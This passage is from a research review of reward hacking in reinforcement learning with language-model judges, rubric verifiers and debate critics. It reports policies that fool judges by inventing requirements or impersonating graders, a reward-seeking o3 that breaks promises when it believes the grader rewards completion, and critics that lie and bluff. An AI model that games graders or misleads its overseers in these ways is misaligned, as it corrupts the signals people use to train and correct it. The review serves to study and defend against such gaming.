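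A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, did even better. It learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and marked the other answer down for ignoring them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, or 99.2% and 97.2% without the benchmark's correction for style.

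### Why the deception carried over

Liu and colleagues trained the small judges in different ways, and the comparison helps explain why gpt-oss-120b accepted the deceptive answers. In the standard recipe, a reasoning judge was first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with reinforcement learning on the scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

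| Training judge | Agreement | Did the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, distilled from brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | No |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Partly |
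| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Yes |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers did not predict whether gpt-oss-120b would catch the policies trained on that judge. Gpt-oss-120b caught the policies trained on the judge with the highest agreement, but not those trained on a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement.

One explanation is that a small judge distilled from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge can exploit gpt-oss-120b too. The best evidence comes from the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, which agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often. Only the one that had copied its reasoning led to policies that exploited gpt-oss-120b. Training a judge on gpt-oss-120b's scores alone did not produce such policies, and neither did giving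 a judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written.

Distillation can't fully explain these results, though. When policies were trained on a distilled judge of 1.7 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually declined, so a judge may need to be a certain size to copy the relevant mistakes. More importantly, none of the small judges had learned from GPT-4.1, which the Llama policies also fooled.

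The other explanation is that the judges already shared a weakness before distillation. They all read the request and the answer as one text and have to work out which parts to treat as instructions. Both Llama policies exploited this, in different ways. On this view, distillation made the small judge harder to fool with simple tricks, and training continued until the policy found a trick that works on language models in general. That would also fit the slow start of the successful runs and the effect of longer reasoning.

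But the two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level on Arena-Hard, even though they also earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b. If every judge had the same weakness, one would expect all successful policies to do about equally well with GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the starting models. It could also mean that some of what the Qwen policies learned works only on gpt-oss-120b and its copies.

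Both explanations are probably partly right. Distillation best explains the difference between the two 4-billion-parameter judges, and a common weakness best explains GPT-4.1's results. Testing the original Qwen3 models, before any training on gpt-oss-120b's outputs, on the deceptive answers could help separate the two explanations. If those models also gave high marks, distillation would not be needed to explain the weakness. Testing judges from other companies would help too, because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

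The more faithfully the judge used for training imitates the judge used for scoring, the less the scoring judge's results can reveal about the trained policy, which limits the design's value as a safety check.

### A panel from three companies

Mahmoud and colleagues used a more independent reference, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which had trained the verifiers that supplied the reward. They compared a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of all rubric criteria in medicine and 20% in science, as judged by the panel's majority, while gpt-oss-120b wrongly credited about 5% in both.

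They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credit were worth 100 points and all three members rejected 40 of those points, the share would be 40%.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
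|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Training against the weak verifier did improve the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher scores from the panel, but the share of bad new credits rose just as much.

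The results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316. GPT-4.1 graded these answers, so the scores still come from a model, though it used a rubric that played no part in training.

The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. The weaker verifier wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. About a third of these errors were for answers that met only part of a requirement, and another third were for answers that implied what they should have stated. In the rest, the verifier accepted something on the right topic that did not match the criterion. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. A stronger verifier therefore seems to have the same weaknesses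 to a lesser degree, which is less reassuring than having different ones.

It is also unclear how many of the strong verifier's remaining errors are real. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well all the models agreed with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, weighting passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the panel was no better on this test than the verifier it was checking. When all three panel members reject an answer that gpt-oss-120b accepted, they are probably right more often than not, but the 15% to 28% figure may include some of their own mistakes. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it agreed with the experts noticeably less often, scoring 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

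### Errors in the rubric

A policy can also game a rubric that the verifier applies perfectly. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention.

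Suppose a rubric gives 90 points for including facts and 10 for avoiding errors. A short, accurate answer covers 40 points' worth of facts and makes no mistakes, so it earns 0.50. A long answer covers 60 points' worth but makes false claims and loses all 10 accuracy points, so it earns 0.60. Training therefore favours the long answer. A meta-verifier would confirm both scores because they follow the rubric, so the rubric has to change, for example by adding penalties or giving accuracy more weight.

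The policy trained with the strong verifier in medicine changed in much the same way. It met 42.5% of the criteria about including things, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of those about avoiding things. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

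The judges without the rubric were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many patients and doctors would share that preference, but this trade-off is what is in dispute, and the 78.4% partly reflects the instructions. The experiment shows that two reasonable standards give sharply different assessments of the trained policy. Ratings from physicians who had seen neither set of instructions would be better evidence of which standard is right.

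Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b, a better verifier, reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The better verifier removed false credits, which had caused part of the decline. The remaining decline is consistent with the imbalance in the rubric, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a rebalanced rubric to confirm the cause.

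They also devised a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing in the middle of training, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training. But the gap only tracks whether the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it cannot reveal a bad rubric. In the strong-verifier medical run, it kept narrowing to the end even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

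### Graders with known faults

The most reliable reference is a program that computes the true score, like the one Arunkumar and colleagues had for explanations of access decisions. The policy started with a true score of 0.731. After 150 steps, it reached the following scores, with two figures where the team ran the experiment twice.

| What supplied the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
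| The exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The program with one access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| A language model that reads which features an explanation names | 0.865 |
| A check of the decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 |
| A reward for naming the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| The program with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
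| A check that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

These results show that a gap between two scores isn't enough to diagnose gaming. One also has to see whether the true score is falling and what the policy has started to do. The grader with one rule missing scored the policy more than 0.3 below its true score by the end, yet the policy learned almost as well as with the exact program. The grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the scores in a group were equal, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. Its reward was perfect and its true score drifted slightly down, but there was hardly any optimisation against the grader.

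The run with a language model as judge is the most encouraging result here. The judge overrated the policy at the start, at 0.884, but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the policy ended level with those trained on the exact program. However, the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a formula handled the rest of the scoring. This left much less room for persuasion than asking a judge to rate an essay. It was also a single run of 150 steps, while the policies of Liu and colleagues needed 700 or more before their scores rose sharply.

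A summary score can mislead even when the reference is exact. Arunkumar and colleagues took the policy that had learned to name too many features and tested it on real access rules from public software. It named nearly every feature, so it missed almost none of the important ones, and its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any version tested. The damage showed only in its precision, the share of named features that mattered, which tied for the lowest.

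An exact program is not available for open-ended answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted a known fault in a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and a second checks for a particular feature, such as self-praise, that earns the answer a bonus. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

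The experiments tested four planted preferences on each of two tasks, following instructions and giving health advice, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. The hacking began at widely different points in training.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio before hacking | Step at which hacking began |
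|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that in that case, training on real quality accidentally spreads the feature until the policy produces it often enough for the bonus to reinforce it. Six runs are few, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that a judge that rewards self-praise was safe. The two combinations with no hacking may have needed longer training.

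Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. Only the fixed format spread slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers prompted the untrained policy directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread.

Anyone who checked only Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, could easily have missed the damage. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits that the planted fault rewarded.

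CHERRL can show that a policy finds a particular fault and when, but not that the rest of the reward is sound, because the supposedly clean score comes from Qwen3.5-27B, the same language model used to detect the planted feature. If the policy found a trick that raised the rubric score itself, the increase would be counted as better quality.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without seeing the separate scores. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what changed, and searches for the step where the change began. Its best version came within 16 steps of the true start in five of the six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that read outputs one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. Still, an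 agent like this might have noticed the refusals that gpt-oss-120b rewarded, because it would have seen that the policy had stopped writing essays.

### Policies that follow whatever the grader wants

The policies described so far could have learned their tricks without any notion of a grader, because certain phrases scored higher. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a policy acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. In a coding task that required the model to promise not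 to use a certain tool, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also grew over training on matters of coding style, though less clearly on some tasks than on others. The results may not extend beyond coding and similar agent tasks. They matter for chains of graders because a policy that acts on such beliefs does not depend on one judge's blind spot. If developers add a second judge and the policy learns what that judge rewards, the policy may try to satisfy both. It could also try to satisfy a reference judge that it recognises as a grader.

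## Experiments that reward a critic for convincing a judge

A critic is harder for a policy to satisfy than a second judge, because the critic gains reward when the policy loses it. The critic grades the policy by writing objections, and the judge's verdict determines which of the two gains reward. The judge in effect grades the critic, so the judge is the top grader in a chain of learned graders.

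Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of training in 2018 and called it debate. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, so that even a weak judge can reward a strong model correctly. But the training rewards persuasion, and either side may find it easier to mislead the judge than to be right.

### Early critics

OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques for people to read. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe it as a first step towards recursive reward modelling. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model on these ratings and trained the critic against it. The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Critics trained without them did much worse, probably because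 raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more quibbles and reported more bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest reward model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. They did not know which balance would train the best policy, since finding out would have taken a separate training run for each setting.

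CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it criticised an answer, contractors reread that answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because people reread only the answers it had criticised. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and passed on fewer invented ones, a check that a chain made only of learned graders lacks.

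Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about a text in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge could not see the text, so a debater could help by reporting what was in it. In mathematics, the judge sees the whole problem and solution, so a critic can help only by finding errors the judge would have missed.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

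In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same weights were used for a solver that wrote solutions and a critic that argued against them. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that can solve about 66% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The solver's reward was r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. They used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

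| What supplied the solver's reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution | 72.6% | 3 |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| The answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points) between training on the judge alone and training on true answers, though the true-answer result comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the peak is higher with a critic. They acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

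After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic even as the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and remained there. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a run that stays near its peak is more useful to them than two extra points.

The critic also kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and c and d the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. The coefficient is

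(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.58. If the solver learns tricks that raise the number of accepted wrong answers from 10 to 20, the coefficient drops to 0.19, while the share of correct verdicts drops only from 85% to 75% and the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90. In the actual runs, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

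Without a critic, the solver began adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. When a critic took part, the solver did not start adding these comments, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

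Slower training may explain some of the stability. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less chance to discover tricks in the same number of steps. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much this matters. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

#### A weaker judge and an extra round

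Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. On its own, this judge fell for the solver's tricks more quickly. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more, although preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a reply. With both a critique and a reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critique alone. Its verdicts were less accurate from the start, but they deteriorated at about the same rate as the normal judge's.

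The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Yet when the judge also saw the reply, it went back to checking the mathematics, possibly because it now had two conflicting accounts to compare.

In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win votes. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the result is not evidence for debate in particular.

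### The critic that hacked the judge

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, and the critic exploited the judge's bias towards longer ones. The critiques grew much longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will usually have this result unless developers restrict the players.

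If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both earn 0 and the solver learns nothing. That could stop accuracy from rising but wouldn't make it collapse, so something else must have pushed the solver in the wrong direction. The few votes the solver still won may have depended on something other than correctness, or the critic's training may have interfered with the solver's, since the two share weights.

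The remedy was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalize the critic for exceeding the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, and the successful runs in the table used these limits.

The length limit may prevent a critic from explaining some errors. Pointing out a dropped minus sign takes few words, but explaining why an argument fails in one case out of six may take several paragraphs. If the critic doesn't have enough room, the judge may accept the solution and training will reinforce the error. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, so they could confirm that their limits worked. Essays have no answer key, so if a critic wins nearly every time, it might be exploiting the judge, or the essays might be bad.

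Even with the limits, the critic was far from honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding earned no votes. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

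Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, comparing it to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so on this view the critic's lying matters only if it makes the solver's reward less accurate. But the solver and critic are the same model, so the model that developers keep has also been trained to argue regardless of the facts. Whether this habit carries over to other tasks is an open question. If it does, it would work against their main aim for debate, which is to stop bad habits learned from faulty rewards from spreading.

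A further experiment suggests that the judge limited how well the critic learned. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used true labels to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

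### Better solutions, worse verdicts

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with open models. Qwen3-30B was both solver and critic on the harder problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In one version the critic had a single turn, and in another the solver replied and the critic then had a final turn.

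The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout. It ended higher than in a run with no critic and lower than in a run that used true answers as the reward. But in the longer version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree at first that "the proposal appears correct", then declare that "the proposal is INCORRECT" in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

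The solver probably improved while the judge got worse because training depends on how the rewards for different solutions compare. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts halves, from 84% to 42%, but training still favours right solutions because they get a higher average reward than wrong ones. Their advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes learning slower and more vulnerable to noise. If the critic won every time, the advantage would disappear, as it may have done in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

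This evidence is weaker than DeepMind's. Wells and colleagues report one run of each version, and they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, all the methods performed about equally well. The critic still learned to make spurious objections, but more slowly.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, so Wells and colleagues held it back by capping each turn at 768 tokens, including its private reasoning. In DeepMind's experiment, there was room to improve at both solving and criticising. Still, in both studies a critic with space to write learned to mislead the judge, and DeepMind's main protection against that is its word limits. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains from a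 rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising objections that the solver can expose as spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

### When a judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers correctly, which a judge must do to supply a good reward. The experiment involved no training, and the critic was free to agree with the solver. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its own answer and no critic replied. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

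| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

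In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepted wrong answers are the errors that a policy can exploit.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the answer alone, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge do less of its own reasoning. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20b worked through the problem itself in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 31%, and mostly summarised what the two sides had claimed. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability. *When does debate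 help a weak judge* (2026), a later write-up by Elasky and colleagues, describes the condition for debate to help as a threshold that the judge's own capability has to reach.

That seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that a weaker judge gained more from extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues also found that further argument after the first critique changed almost no verdicts. But the studies measure different things, and a reply that doesn't change current verdicts could still remove the reward for a bluff that the critic would otherwise learn over hundreds of training steps. In addition, DeepMind's weakened judge was a capable model with its reasoning turned off, so it may have been above the threshold.

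Training also changes how informative a critic's objection is. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree, so its disagreement was evidence that an answer was wrong, and in the successful pairs the judge became almost exactly as accurate as the critic. A critic rewarded with 1 − r learns to object to everything. Its disagreement is then no longer evidence about the answer, and the judge has to evaluate the content of the objection. A test of an untrained critic could therefore overstate how much the same critic will help once training begins.

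Some judges may do better without debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar science and technology. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Human non-experts, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%.

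### Whether the critic has to keep learning

A fixed critic would need less compute than a trained one and could not learn to exploit the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) tested one without reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. When the judge also saw an ordinary critique, selection made them more accurate. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

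In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than no critic. Different amounts of optimisation could explain the disagreement. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples can only find tricks that the solver already produces fairly often, whereas long training can teach the solver new ones that a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's researchers caution that they may have applied too little optimisation pressure to reveal a trained critic's value.

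Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, observed a policy learning to get around a fixed critic. They trained models to write short biographies, and the critic had to name one fact in each that was likely to be false. The fixed critic soon became ineffective, and by the end of training about 81% of the facts it named were true, compared with about 60% for a critic that kept learning. On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

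### Paying only for flaws that exist

RLAC's more important change is to remove persuasion from the critic's reward. An external validator checks the one flaw that the critic names. For biographies, it looks the fact up in Wikipedia, and for code, it runs the test case that the critic proposes. The critic earns 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't, and the policy earns the opposite. The rewards are opposed, as in debate, but the critic gains nothing from emphatic language or invented flaws. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checks whether reported flaws are real, but it is a learned model that a verifier might fool.

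The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 fact checks. Training on a check of every fact took 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%, while training on a conventional reward model reached only 72.3%. The same Wikipedia-based tool supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the scores are not fully independent of the training. A policy could also raise its score by stating only safe facts.

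Wu and colleagues checked for that by counting the facts. These results are from a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, partly because it trained the policy to write less. In the last row, where the validator's verdicts were random, the critic and policy still competed for reward, but the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. Competition between two models does not make a reward track the truth unless the validator has some access to the truth.

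### Rewarding criticism that improves the answer

No validator can confirm that a story's ending is unconvincing. For such tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) rewards a critic for helping the policy revise its answer. Unlike a critic in a debate, this one gains nothing from making the policy lose. The paper compares three rewards, all with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The first depends on how good the critique looks, regardless of the revision. The second depends on how much better the revised answer is than the original. For the third, the judge reads the original answer, the critique and the revision together, and checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect improved.

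Each simple reward has a weakness. A critique can look good but be impossible for the policy to act on. A revision can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique, since just asking the policy to try again raised its score by about one point. Kim and colleagues reduce this second problem by comparing four critiques of the same answer, so that improvement that would have happened anyway mostly cancels out. A more serious risk is that the critic learns to recommend changes, such as extra length, that raise the judge's score without improving the answer.

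The results below are gains on WritingBench, a writing test on which the 8-billion-parameter policy started at 72.3 out of 100. The last column shows the gain for the policy's own first drafts after it trained on revisions that a judge preferred to the originals.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Gain after training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, with no training as a critic | 1.5 | 3.1 |
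| Rewarded for the critique | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the improvement | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Rewarded for both together | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Both together, retrained as the policy improves | – | 4.4 |

The critiques themselves mattered, since one revision gained only 0.6 points when Kim and colleagues gave the policy a critique of some other answer. But the three rewards led to policies that scored within a point of each other, and an automatic evaluator supplied all the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120b for 89.5% of 200 prompts. This agreement makes a quirk of one judge less likely, but it would not reveal a weakness that both share.

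As an outside check, three university students compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which policy had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the policy trained with the combined reward to the original policy by 42 to 3, and to the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques by 35 to 7. They also preferred the version with a retrained critic to the one without by 36 to 5. They did not compare the three rewards with each other, so the evidence that the combined reward is better than the simpler two still comes from learned graders.

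## Audits of judges: which errors get exploited and how far judges share them

Training a policy against a chain of graders is expensive, so developers would like to know beforehand which of the graders' errors the policy will exploit. Audits usually count how often a grader accepts each trick on a list of known ones. But a policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces, and an audit of the grader alone doesn't show which tricks those are.

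In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sample the policy before training to see how often it produces each trick, then multiply that rate by the grader's false-accept rate for the trick to get its exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step, 256 in their experiments, gives the expected number of times the trick is rewarded per step. If the policy produces a trick 4% of the time and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about 6.1 times per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.6).

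### Which trick a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges had the reference answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it, but several often accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The experiments covered 14 kinds of trick, including random characters and confident claims that the answer was right.

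The untrained policy produced these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to reinforce within the 300 steps of each run. The team therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and a trick that was common in one starting policy was rare in another. The team could then vary how often a policy produced a trick without changing the judge.

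Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of test answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. The policy exploited a trick in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited was the trick with the highest exposure. The trick with the highest false-accept rate came first in only six, and the trick that the policy produced most often came first in two.

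The false-accept rate is still informative. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exploited tricks had higher exposure than unexploited ones in about 97% of comparisons, and a higher false-accept rate in about 94%. Exposure helps most in predicting which trick will spread first when a judge accepts several.

The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved it. This is probably because a trick has to be rewarded a few hundred times before it takes over. In the 12 runs, the first trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by that point.

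All 12 cases occurred on problems that the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, even tricks with as many as 9.4 expected rewards per step did not spread. GRPO explains much of the difference. If a share q of the answers in a group of eight passes, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

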